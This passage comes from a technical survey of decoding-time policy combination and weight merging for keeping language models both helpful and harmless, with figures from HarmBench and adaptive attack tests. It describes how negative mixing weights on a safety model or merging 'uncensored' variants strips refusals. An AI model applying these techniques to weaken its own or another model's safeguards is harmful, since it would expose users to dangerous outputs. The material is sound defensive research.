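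Learned value functions rarely meet this condition for every possible text. A second theorem requires only that the errors be small on average over the ideal policy's replies, and it does not need exact scores for complete replies. In return, it guarantees only that most of the ideal policy's replies keep a reasonable probability. This keeps good replies available but does not limit bad ones, so it is less useful for safety than a guarantee in the other direction.

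The experiments support the theory on small problems. In the task with three letters, VGB with trained value functions came closer to the correct distribution than ordinary token-by-token steering, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for ordinary steering. The two methods did about equally well on the variety of the test cases and the types of data in them. In the task without the letter "e", a language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits mostly came with extra computation. None of the tasks involved harmful requests.

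Other programs check each step before accepting it instead of backtracking. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a model proposes the next step of a solution, and the program accepts it with a probability based on a verifier's score and an estimated value. After a fixed number of rejections, the program chooses one of the rejected steps and continues. It writes several solutions and takes the most common answer. Accepting a rejected step makes sense in mathematics, where a doubtful step may still lead to the right result, but a program that enforces a safety rule would have to stop or refuse.

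## Combining a harmless policy with a helpful one during decoding

A developer can tune one copy of a model to be harmless and another to be helpful, then combine their predictions for each token. The balance between the two can be changed later without retraining either. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the best combination for a weighted sum of rewards and tests it on several sets of models.

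### Why the best policy is a product

Suppose every model starts from the same reference model and maximises its own reward R_i with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy for each reward then has the closed form given earlier:

π_i(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(R_i(x, y)/β)

Raising each policy to the power of its mixing weight w_i and multiplying the results gives

Π π_i(y|x)^w_i ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(Σ w_i) × exp(Σ w_i R_i(x, y)/β)

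If the mixing weights add up to one, the right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward Σ w_i R_i under the same penalty. The developer can therefore combine the policies without having the rewards used to train them. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) also covers weights that do not add up to one, by including the reference model in the product with exponent 1 − Σ w_i.

Suppose the harmless model complies with a certain harmful request 0.1% of the time and the helpful model complies 90% of the time, and both decline the rest of the time. With equal weights, the score is √(0.001 × 0.9) = 0.030 for complying and √(0.999 × 0.1) = 0.316 for declining, so the combined model complies 8.7% of the time. Giving the harmless model 80% of the weight reduces this to 0.6%.

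Haarnoja and colleagues used the same averaging on the robot. It is exact here because a whole reply counts as a single choice, with no later steps whose value could be wrong.

### Which penalties allow it

Shi and colleagues extend the result to other penalties of the form

β × the expected value of f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with y drawn from the reference model

The KL penalty uses f(u) = u log u. The theorem requires f to be strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere) and continuously differentiable, with no finite slope at zero. Under these conditions, the best policy π_i for reward R_i satisfies R_i = β f'(π_i/π_ref) plus a constant, where f' is the slope of f. The developer can therefore use each policy to recover its reward for every possible reply, up to that constant, then average the rewards and convert the result back into a policy.

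The KL divergence in either direction and the Jensen-Shannon divergence meet these conditions. Total variation and the chi-squared divergence do not, because their slope at zero is finite. A policy trained with either of these as the penalty can give some replies exactly zero probability, and its probabilities then can't be used to tell how bad those replies were.

An example with no penalty shows why this matters. The first model's rewards for four replies are 1, −1, 0 and 0.5, and the second model's are −1, 1, 0 and 0.5. The first model always writes the first reply and the second model always writes the second, but the fourth reply has the highest average reward. If the third and fourth replies swapped rewards, both models would behave the same way, so no method that uses only the two policies could determine which reply is the better compromise. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss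 can be arbitrarily large for any penalty with a finite slope at zero.

### When the models are imperfect

Training never reaches the best policy exactly. Let p_i be the ideal policy for reward R_i and π_i the policy that training produced. For the KL penalty, Shi and colleagues prove that

V* − V ≤ 2 exp(C) × L

The left-hand side is the loss from multiplying the trained policies instead of the ideal ones. The proof measures this loss as a KL divergence, so multiplying it by β gives the regret in units of reward. L is the largest difference between log p_i and log π_i across all models, prompts and replies. C bounds the KL divergence from the reference model to each of the trained and ideal policies. The proof needs C because the product of the policies, summed over all replies, is at least exp(−C), and dividing by a small sum can magnify errors.

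A shorter argument gives a bound without exp(C). If every log-probability is wrong by at most L, then so is the weighted sum of log-probabilities for each reply, and the logarithm of the total over all replies also changes by at most L. The log-probability of any reply under the combined policy is therefore wrong by at most 2L, and so the KL divergence is at most 2L. With C = 3 and L = 0.1, the published bound is 4.0 and this one is 0.2.

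The shorter argument also limits the probability of each harmful reply to at most exp(2L) times its probability under the ideal combination. But L covers whole replies, including ones that never appeared in training. If the log-probability of each token can be wrong by 0.01, L can reach 5 for a 500-token reply, which makes exp(2L) about 22,000.

Imperfect models can still combine well. Shi and colleagues stopped training three Mistral 7B models early and combined them with equal weights. With the KL penalty, the combination averaged 59.5 across five measures of quality, and the best single model averaged 59.0. With one of the other penalties, the combination scored 56.0, below the best single model's 57.2.

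### Experiments with harmless and helpful models

For the main test of safety and helpfulness, Shi and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different reward model, for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. The table shows the average scores from these reward models on 2,000 prompts.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
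|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.60 | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.40 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |

The weights control the trade-off predictably, but harmlessness only partly survives. With 10% of the weight on the harmless model, the combination closes 11% of the gap in harmlessness between the helpful model and the harmless one. With 40%, it closes 59% but loses most of the helpfulness. These scores don't measure how many replies were harmful.

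A second experiment combined three Tülu models based on Llama 2: a 7-billion-parameter coding model, a 13-billion-parameter safety model and a 13-billion-parameter general assistant. On ToxiGen, the coding model gave toxic replies 5% of the time and the safety model never did. With weights of 75% on coding, 10% on safety and 15% on the general assistant, toxicity fell to 0.58% and the coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1. With nearly equal weights, toxicity fell to 0.01%, but the coding score dropped to 22.0, below that of every model in the mixture. Developers therefore can't assume that a combination's score will fall between those of its parts.

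The mixing weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues tuned one Alpaca 7B model towards better answers and another towards safer ones, then gave the first a weight of 5 and the second a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the first model alone to −14.88 for the combination, while helpfulness barely changed, and the combination gave an enthusiastic answer to a request for help with arson. Anyone who controls the mixing weights can use a safety model to make the system more harmful.

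### Why averaging parameters has no such guarantee

Averaging the models' parameters takes less compute than running every model at each token. In the test with three rewards, averaging gave higher helpfulness and lower harmlessness than multi-objective decoding at all ten mixtures, and a lower weighted total at seven of them.

Shi and colleagues prove that averaging models' parameters cannot always produce the best policy for a combined reward. In their example, three copies of a two-layer network are each trained to prefer a different one of three replies, and each stores its preference in a different hidden unit. Averaging them with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ scales each preference by its coefficient in both layers, so the logits become λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². If the combined reward weights the three preferences by 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any shared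 constant. The coefficients would then have to add up to at least 1.39, but in an average they add up to 1.

Two networks can also compute the same function with different parameters. Reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves its output unchanged, because the signs cancel when the network multiplies the matrices. After this change to the last two layers of one of two T5 models, averaging the models' parameters worked noticeably worse, although each model still behaved as before. Averaging parameters is equivalent to multi-objective decoding if the models differ only in a linear final layer.

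### Multiplying whole answers or single tokens

The theorem multiplies the probabilities of whole replies, but a program cannot compute the product for every possible reply. Shi and colleagues instead choose one token at a time, taking the one with the highest weighted product. They acknowledge that this can reduce performance.

Kurennoy and colleagues give the exact rule for the next token v after the text h. For two models, it is

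p(v|h) ∝ π₁(v|h)^w₁ × π₂(v|h)^w₂ × F(h, v)

where F is the sum, over all possible continuations after v, of the two models' probabilities for the continuation raised to the same powers. F is 1 if the models agree on every continuation and smaller if they do not. Ordinary decoding leaves it out and so gives too much probability to tokens that lead to disagreement.

As mentioned earlier, F is the text counterpart of Hunt and colleagues' divergence correction. To see why, split off the first token v' of each continuation:

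F(h, v) = Σ π₁(v'|hv)^w₁ × π₂(v'|hv)^w₂ × F(hv, v'), summing over v'

with F = 1 at the end of the reply. Now define C = −β log F. Taking the logarithm of both sides and multiplying by −β gives

C(h, v) = −β log Σ π₁(v'|hv)^w₁ × π₂(v'|hv)^w₂ × exp(−C(hv, v')/β)

This is Hunt and colleagues' update with temperature β and no discount. It has no expectation over next states because the transitions are deterministic. Their theorem uses an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, but adding β log π_ref to each model's reward converts the bonus into the penalty. Since the weights sum to one, the combined reward contains this term exactly once. In the Enter/Stay example, C was the amount by which averaging overvalued Enter.

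Leaving out F probably makes the combined policy less safe. A harmless and a helpful model may both begin with a friendly sentence, then differ in whether they give the dangerous details. Without F, such an opening is too likely. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which a partial correction raised harmlessness and lowered helpfulness.

In that experiment, Kurennoy and colleagues also found that the average KL divergence between the token-by-token policy and the exact product was at least 0.063, 0.280 and 0.158 when the helpful model had 25%, 50% and 75% of the weight, respectively. For a model tuned for accurate mathematics and another tuned for short answers, the lower bounds ranged from 0.742 to 1.644. For this second pair, the correction made answers shorter and 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate.

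The gap shrinks quickly as the models become more alike. When the differences between their logits are already small, halving all of them reduces the divergence by a factor of about 16. A strong KL penalty during training limits each model's drift, so it also makes the models easier to combine.

Chan and colleagues correct the gap during generation by extending many partial replies in parallel and keeping more copies of those with a high weight. This avoids generating complete replies that the program would then discard.

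Hamidieh and colleagues compared the uncorrected rule with models trained directly on the combined rewards. One set of experts used a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, and about half of its training prompts were harmful requests. Across this set and another based on reward models, the combinations achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gained by direct training. For helpfulness and harmlessness, however, the combination's median KL divergence from the directly trained model was still 58% of the original reference model's. The combination can therefore achieve a similar reward while behaving quite differently. The researchers did not test whether it reproduces rare failures.

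### How helpfulness can pay for harm

Even the exact product only maximises the weighted sum of rewards, so a strong preference for complying can still outweigh a weaker one for declining, as it did in the first example with three replies.

Raising the compliance of the helpful model above from 90% to 99.99% would raise the combination's compliance from 8.7% to 76%, even with the same harmless model. Putting more weight on harmlessness increases the penalty for each point of harm, but a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh it.

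### Protecting the worst-scoring objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, replace the weighted sum with a max-min rule, which tries to improve whichever objective is doing worst. They describe it as a game in which the policy π maximises

λ Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL(π‖π_ref)

and an opponent chooses the weights w to make the result as small as possible. V_g is the expected reward for objective g, and λ is an inverse temperature.

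The program does not need to search over policies, because the best policy for any fixed weights has the usual exponential form. At each step, the reference model writes several candidate blocks of text, and a separate value function scores them for each objective. The program starts with equal weights and adjusts them to minimise

Σ π_ref(z) × exp(λ Σ w_g V_g(z)), summing over candidate blocks z

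It then keeps the block with the highest weighted value. The search minimises a convex function, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

Suppose there are three equally likely blocks and λ is 10. The opponent gives 31% of the weight to helpfulness and 69% to safety.

| Block | Helpfulness | Safety | Value with equal weights | Value with worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
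| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Equal weights select block A, whose helpfulness pays for its low safety. The max-min rule selects B.

The researchers tested this with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using 16 candidates of 16 tokens each. On a dataset with five objectives, equal weights reduced safety to improve the others, while the max-min rule raised the safety score, which was the lowest. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the max-min rule also achieved a higher worst-case reward than multi-objective decoding and parameter averaging.

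The advantage was less clear when GPT-4o judged the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply won if the lower of its two scores beat the reference model's lower score on the same prompt. The max-min rule won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. With about a thousand prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance. On another dataset, the max-min rule stayed ahead of equal weights with up to ten objectives, but both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

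The method lowers average reward somewhat and takes about ten times as long per token as ordinary generation. Most of the extra time goes to writing and scoring the candidates, since controlled decoding with fixed weights is only slightly faster. Son and colleagues avoided the slowdown by training a model on the method's replies. This model generates at normal speed and won 57.9% of the comparisons.

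The rule protects every objective equally, which is a more serious problem for safety. Suppose a refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and a partly harmful answer scores 0.4 for both. With equal weights, the refusal has the higher total, but the max-min rule selects the partly harmful answer because its lowest score is higher. The rule also depends on the rewards having comparable scales, since adding a constant to the safety score can change which objective scores lowest.

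### A penalty when any one reward is low

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the weighted sum but subtract a shared penalty that becomes large when any one reward is low. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that favours replies with a serious failure of any kind. The combined policy is

π(y|x) ∝ Π π_k⁺(y|x)^α_k / π⁻(y|x)^γ

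where the positive weights α_k minus the negative weight γ add up to one. To generate text, the program adds the positive policies' logits with their weights and subtracts γ times the negative policy's logits.

During training, the model writes four replies to each prompt, and each reward scores every reply relative to the others. The program converts each relative score to a number between 0 and 1, then takes the geometric mean of each reply's numbers. The lower this mean, the more the negative policy learns to favour the reply, and the more the combined policy avoids it.

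For example, a reply with relative scores of 3 for helpfulness and −3 for safety has these converted to 0.953 and 0.047, with a geometric mean of 0.21. A reply that scores 0 on both has a geometric mean of 0.5. An ordinary sum gives the two replies the same total, but the shared penalty counts heavily against the first. With a safety score of −3, its geometric mean could not exceed 0.22, however helpful it became.

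Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares PRISM with training a single policy on the summed rewards.

| Test prompts | Helpfulness, summed rewards | Helpfulness, PRISM | Harmlessness, summed rewards | Harmlessness, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 6.36 |

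PRISM improved both helpfulness and harmlessness on all three datasets, so it did not become more harmless by becoming less helpful. But harmlessness rose by only 0.02 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains many harmful requests. It is unclear how much the shared penalty contributed, because the researchers removed the negative policy only in a test of tool use. In that test, one measure of accuracy fell from 36.2% to 34.8% and another from 53.5% to 52.8%.

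The penalty has a finite weight, so enough helpfulness can still outweigh it. In one set of tool-use tests, γ was just 0.05. The scores are also relative to the other replies to the same prompt, so if all four are harmful, the least harmful one still gets a good safety score.

PRISM cannot combine models that different developers trained separately. Its policies share one network and differ only in a learned prefix, and the combined policy generates the training replies. Training the negative policy requires all the rewards at once, so adding an objective means retraining it. The advantage is that the system needs only one copy of the network. Responses took an average of 2.04 seconds with two rewards and 2.01 seconds with a single policy, although each additional prefix requires more computation.

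## Merging a mathematics skill into a safety-trained model

Developers often add skills by merging models' weights because, unlike combining models during decoding, this produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the base model. The exact results for multiplied policies hold only approximately for merged models, and whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests depends on the skill, the base model and the test.

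### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

The simplest method is task arithmetic, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes. The developer takes the task vector τ of a copy fine-tuned on mathematics and adds a multiple of it to the base:

new weights = θ₀ + λτ

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights and λ is the merge strength. With one skill and λ = 1, the result is the fine-tuned copy, so any loss of safety at that strength comes from the fine-tuning.

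The models being merged must be fine-tuned from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that reordering a network's hidden units moves its weights around without changing its behaviour. Two networks trained from scratch will usually have their units in different orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated features, whereas fine-tuned copies of one base keep the base's order.

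When several task vectors change the same weight, they can cancel out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with this in three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest 20% of the changes and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign.

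The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model. If three task vectors change a weight by +0.9, +0.3 and −0.4, their sum is positive, so TIES averages only the two positive changes, which gives +0.6 before scaling by λ. A plain average would give +0.27. If the −0.4 came from a safety module, TIES would discard that module's change to this weight.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets randomly chosen changes in a task vector to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by 10, so a change of 0.02 becomes either 0 or 0.2 and is still 0.02 on average. But the expected squared length of the task vector grows tenfold. Developers often use DARE before the last two steps of TIES, a combination called DARE-TIES.

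### Why adding weights resembles adding logits

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, shows how merging relates to the logit methods. Let f be the logit of one token after a given prompt, and add two task vectors with strengths α and β:

f(θ₀ + ατ₁ + βτ₂) = f(θ₀) + α g·τ₁ + β g·τ₂ + ½α² τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½β² τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + αβ τ₁ᵀHτ₂ + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient of f at the base's weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. To first order, each task vector adds its own change to the logit, whatever the other one does. Adding logit changes multiplies policies, so the merged model approximately follows the rule

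p(token) ∝ p₁(token) × p₂(token) / p₀(token)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities with one task vector added and p₀ is the base's probability. Proxy-tuning uses the same rule, and the earlier calculation in which each module adds its own shift to the log-odds of refusing also applies.

The terms in α² and β² involve one task vector each, so a developer who tests each skill alone has already measured their effect. The cross term αβ τ₁ᵀHτ₂ appears only when both vectors are present. It is the leading part of the interference between the two skills, although *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the field has no established formal definition of interference.

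Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request are the product of two weights, both equal to 2. The log-odds are then 4, and the model refuses 98.2% of the time. One skill lowers the first weight by 0.5, and another lowers the second by 0.5. Each skill alone reduces the log-odds to 3, so adding the two reductions gives a predicted value of 2, or a refusal rate of 88.1%. The merged model's log-odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a refusal rate of 90.5%. The difference of 0.25 is the cross term, the product of the two weight changes, and here it makes refusal more likely than predicted. If one skill had raised its weight by 0.5 instead, the cross term would have been −0.25. Halving both weight changes halves each skill's own effect but reduces the cross term to a quarter, which is why weak merges are more predictable.

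There is also a bound for merging at half strength. Song and Zheng give a standard result for averaging two models, and averaging the base with its fine-tuned copy is the same as adding half the task vector. If the curvature of a loss never exceeds K, then

loss(θ₀ + ½τ) ≤ ½ loss(θ₀) + ½ loss(θ₀ + τ) + (K/8)‖τ‖²

The loss could be any smooth measure of harmful behaviour. If the task vector is short, the merged model is at most slightly worse on that measure than the average of the base and the fine-tuned copy. Nobody knows K for a large language model, so the bound explains why small updates merge well but can't be used to guarantee that any particular merge will go well.

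### How good the approximation is

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the first-order approximation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They added eight image-recognition skills to each model, then repeated the merge using only the first-order terms. Average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1% for the smallest model and from 85.1% to 75.2% for the largest, so the higher-order terms contribute a good deal to a merged model's accuracy. But the first-order models retained a larger share of their accuracy on each separate skill, as one would expect if the skills interfered less.

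They argue that successful task arithmetic requires a property they call weight disentanglement, rather than linearity. Each task vector must change the model's output only for inputs that belong to its own task. A mathematics vector with this property would not change the model's answers to harmful requests. In their tests, the property held approximately for weak merges and broke down as the merge strengths rose above 1.

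In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured interference between adapters they trained for different tasks on the language model Qwen2.5 1.5B. They merged the adapters in pairs at 36 combinations of strengths and compared the merged model's next-token probabilities with those predicted by adding the two adapters' logit changes. On code prompts, the average discrepancy, as a share of how far the merge moved the model from its base, was 2.5% for code and mathematics and 8.5% for code and safety. It was about 0.4% for a code vector paired with a random direction.

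Adding logits is thus a good first approximation, but a worse one when one of the skills is safety. The gap between the two pairs also depended on the prompt. It was about six points on code prompts and close to zero on mathematics prompts. On another set of code prompts it was 6.9 points, but only 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts into the format used to train the adapters. The experiment covers only the first token of each reply, and safety was itself an adapter on a model with no safety training, so it doesn't show how well existing refusal behavior survives.

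Low interference does not make a merge safe either. In a companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) took merged models that had lost their skills and removed the interaction between the task vectors from the models' activations. This repaired none of the damage, which came from the task vectors' separate effects. Zhu did not test safety, but a mathematics vector could likewise reduce refusals without interacting with another task vector.

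A developer who adds several skills can estimate these effects without computing derivatives. *MAP* (2024) fits a quadratic formula that predicts a merged model's score from the merge strengths. For two task vectors, the formula has six coefficients, which the paper's example fits using 20 test merges. A developer could fit refusal rates the same way, although the fit would be reliable only for prompts and strengths similar to those tested.

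### 120 merges on fixed prompts

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging skills into a safety-trained model without regard to safety can make it less safe. They used a classifier to score replies to fixed prompts. To address the problem, they created synthetic safety data and used it to optimise each merge.

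*When Skills Meet Safety* (August 2026) introduced SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark that varies the merged models more systematically. The researchers started with three base models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They merged each base with either a mathematics skill, which they trained on worked problems, or a public "uncensored" version of the same base, whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse. Using four merging methods at five strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, they produced 120 merged models.

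Each model answered the 400 text prompts of HarmBench. An answer counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3 judged it unsafe. This rule agreed with human labels on 84 of 100 sampled answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four methods.

| Base and added skill | Before merging | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.6 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
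| Qwen, mathematics | 20 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 20 | 26 | 47 | 61 |
| Llama, mathematics | 17 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama, uncensored | 17 | 19 | 30 | 54 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48 | 51 | 65 | 65 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48 | 51 | 60 | 64 |

On Qwen and Llama, the uncensored skill made the model steadily less safe, while the mathematics skill seemed to make it safer. On Mistral, which was already much less safe, the mathematics skill reduced safety at least as much as the uncensored one. The researchers conclude that a harmless skill can erode weak safety training but not strong safety training. This is plausible but not well established, because only one of the base models had weak safety training.

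The Taylor argument predicts that the log-odds of a harmful answer should rise by equal amounts as the merge strength increases. In the uncensored merges on Qwen, they rose by 0.36, 0.35, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.09 over the five steps, so the prediction is about right for weak merges and fails near full strength. This check is rough because an average over 400 prompts mixes requests the model refuses firmly with others it almost answers.

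The four methods never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points in the same setting. This is weak evidence about which method is safest when a developer merges several skills, because each merge added only one task vector. TIES therefore had no conflicting signs to resolve, and averaging the base with a single skill model is the same operation as task arithmetic.

### Why mathematics seemed to make models safer

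Merging the mathematics skill into Qwen at a strength of 0.6 reduced its harmful answers by about 41 out of 400. The researchers found that most of the improvement came from requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the prompts.

HarmBench normally scores copyright requests by checking whether the reply reproduces the protected text. SkillSafe-Bench used the two classifiers instead, and a classifier can flag a reply that looks like a song or a book passage even if the model made it up. The classifiers flagged 21% of the copyright replies. When the researchers applied HarmBench's check to the replies from the base and the mathematics merges, it flagged none.

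The unmerged base's score was therefore worse than it should have been, and the mathematics merges produced fewer replies that triggered the false alarm. These results suggest that this mathematics skill did little or no harm to Qwen and Llama on fixed prompts, but they don't show that it improved their safety.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) found that mathematics training did make the same two models less safe. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, raised the share of unsafe replies to harmful prompts from 11.3% to 28.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 14.2% to 22.1% for Qwen2.5. A merge at strength 1.0 is equivalent to a fine-tuned model, so the two experiments are comparable in this respect. They used different training problems, harmful prompts and scoring rules, and it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement. Developers can't assume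 that a task vector is harmless because it came from mathematics.

### Adaptive tests

SkillSafe-Bench also reports adaptive tests on a random sample of 50 prompts. In the first of these tests, the attack success rate of Qwen's mathematics merge at strength 0.6 rose to 28%, from 10% on fixed prompts. Every prompt whose result changed went from safe to unsafe. The rate for the corresponding Llama merge rose from 6% to 12%, which could be chance. For Mistral, it fell from 64% to 54%.

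A second, stronger adaptive test succeeded on 66% to 76% of prompts with Qwen's mathematics merges but only 22% to 24% with Llama's. The researchers used the same test on three more bases. The table compares each base with its mathematics merge at strength 0.6, in percent.

| Base | Fixed prompts, unmerged | Fixed prompts, merged | Adaptive, unmerged | Adaptive, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
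| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Gemma had the best score on fixed prompts but still failed on 60% of the adaptive ones. Most of this weakness was there before the merge, so the base models were much less safe than the fixed prompts suggested. Only the larger Qwen model became noticeably worse after merging, failing on eight more prompts out of 50. Safety mostly survived these merges, if survival means doing no worse than the base.

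The ranking of the models also depends on the adaptive test. Under the weaker test, the Phi-4-mini merge failed on 32% of prompts and the Gemma merge on 4%, the reverse of their order in the table. A low failure rate shows that one search with a limited budget found few failures, and a better search could find more.

### Measuring overlap with a safety subspace

*When Skills Meet Safety* also proposes a way to screen a task vector before merging it. The researchers subtract the weights of an uncensored version of the base model from those of the base model to estimate the weight changes responsible for refusing. In each layer, the few directions that account for most of this difference (its leading singular vectors) span what the researchers call the safety subspace.

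As a check, they removed the single strongest direction from Qwen. Its attack success rate on fixed prompts rose from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K score fell only from 80% to 79%. The direction therefore matters much more for refusal than for mathematics.

The overlap is the share of a task vector's squared length that lies in the safety subspace. If a layer's update were (3, 4) and the safety direction were (1, 0), the overlap would be 9/25, or 36%. For Qwen, the mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law skills all had overlaps of about 0.1%. This is no more than chance would produce, since a random update to a layer with 4,000 outputs would have an overlap of 0.2% with any eight directions. The uncensored model had an overlap of 99%, but this is partly because the researchers had used the same kind of model to define the subspace.

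The repair, called SubSafe-Merge, removes the overlapping part before adding the task vector:

new weights = θ₀ + λ(τ − the part of τ in the safety subspace)

In the example, the update (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The next table shows attack success rates in percent for the uncensored skill at strength 0.6. The adaptive figures come from the weaker adaptive test.

| Base | Fixed, unmerged | Fixed, plain merge | Fixed, repaired | Adaptive, unmerged | Adaptive, plain merge | Adaptive, repaired |
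|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20 | 46 | 18 | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama | 17 | 31 | 18 | 22 | 34 | 16 |
| Mistral | 48 | 59 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 66 |

The repair restored each base's original score on fixed prompts, and the models' scores on GSM8K hardly changed. However, removing 99% of a task vector's squared length leaves almost nothing to merge, so the result should be close to the unmerged base. The experiment doesn't show that the method can separate a useful skill from harmful changes when one task vector contains both. The repair also didn't make Qwen robust, since the repaired merge and the unmerged base both failed on 76% of prompts under the stronger adaptive test.

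The screen also misses most other ways of losing safety. A model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions had an overlap of 3.4%, yet merging it into Qwen raised the attack success rate on fixed prompts from 20% to 28%, and it was 29% after the repair. Another uncensored model, which had been trained further to stop it refusing, had an overlap of 0.1%, the same as a mathematics skill. Merging it raised the rate to 47%, and the repair lowered it only to 45%. With a third uncensored model, whose overlap was 32%, the repair lowered the rate from 62% to 42%.

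Across six public uncensored versions of Qwen, overlap was a poor predictor of harmful answers. Five of them gave harmful answers to between 42% and 68% of the prompts, though their overlaps ranged from 0.1% to 99%. High overlap is a good reason to reject a module, but a module with low overlap can still be unsafe, so testing the module directly would be more informative.

### Repairing a merge with safety-trained updates

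Djuhera and colleagues add safety back instead of removing part of the new skill. Their method, SafeMERGE, starts with a fine-tuned model and a second adapter trained on harmful requests with safe replies. In each layer, it compares the fine-tuned update with that update's projection onto a safety subspace, derived from the difference between a developer's chat model and its untuned base. If the cosine similarity falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, SafeMERGE replaces the layer's update with a weighted average of the fine-tuned update and the second adapter's update. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

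The results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K are good. The table gives, in percent, GSM8K accuracy and the share of unsafe replies to one set of harmful prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, SafeMERGE | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
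| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and removed most or all of the added harm. The safety scores come from fixed prompts, so they don't show whether the repaired models would resist an adaptive test.

SafeMERGE's rule for choosing layers seems to contradict the overlap screen, since SafeMERGE flags low similarity to the safety subspace and SubSafe-Merge flags high overlap. Neither measure depends on whether an update strengthens or weakens refusals. If the safety subspace in a layer had a single direction, an update that exactly reversed the safety training would have the highest possible similarity, and SafeMERGE would leave it in place. SafeMERGE is therefore better suited to ordinary skills that have drifted away from safety training than to a module designed to undo it.

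*When Skills Meet Safety* directly compares the two repairs and reports that they performed about equally well on Qwen. But its version of SafeMERGE sets a layer's update to zero when its overlap is high, which is quite different from the procedure Djuhera and colleagues describe. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the original SafeMERGE would handle an uncensored module.

*LED-Merging* (2025) addresses the harder problem of combining a safety-trained model with a separate specialist. It uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most to each model and tries to keep their updates from conflicting. With Llama 3 8B, HarmBench attacks succeeded 21.5% of the time against the safety-trained model, 61.25% against the code specialist, and 14.75% against the merged model.

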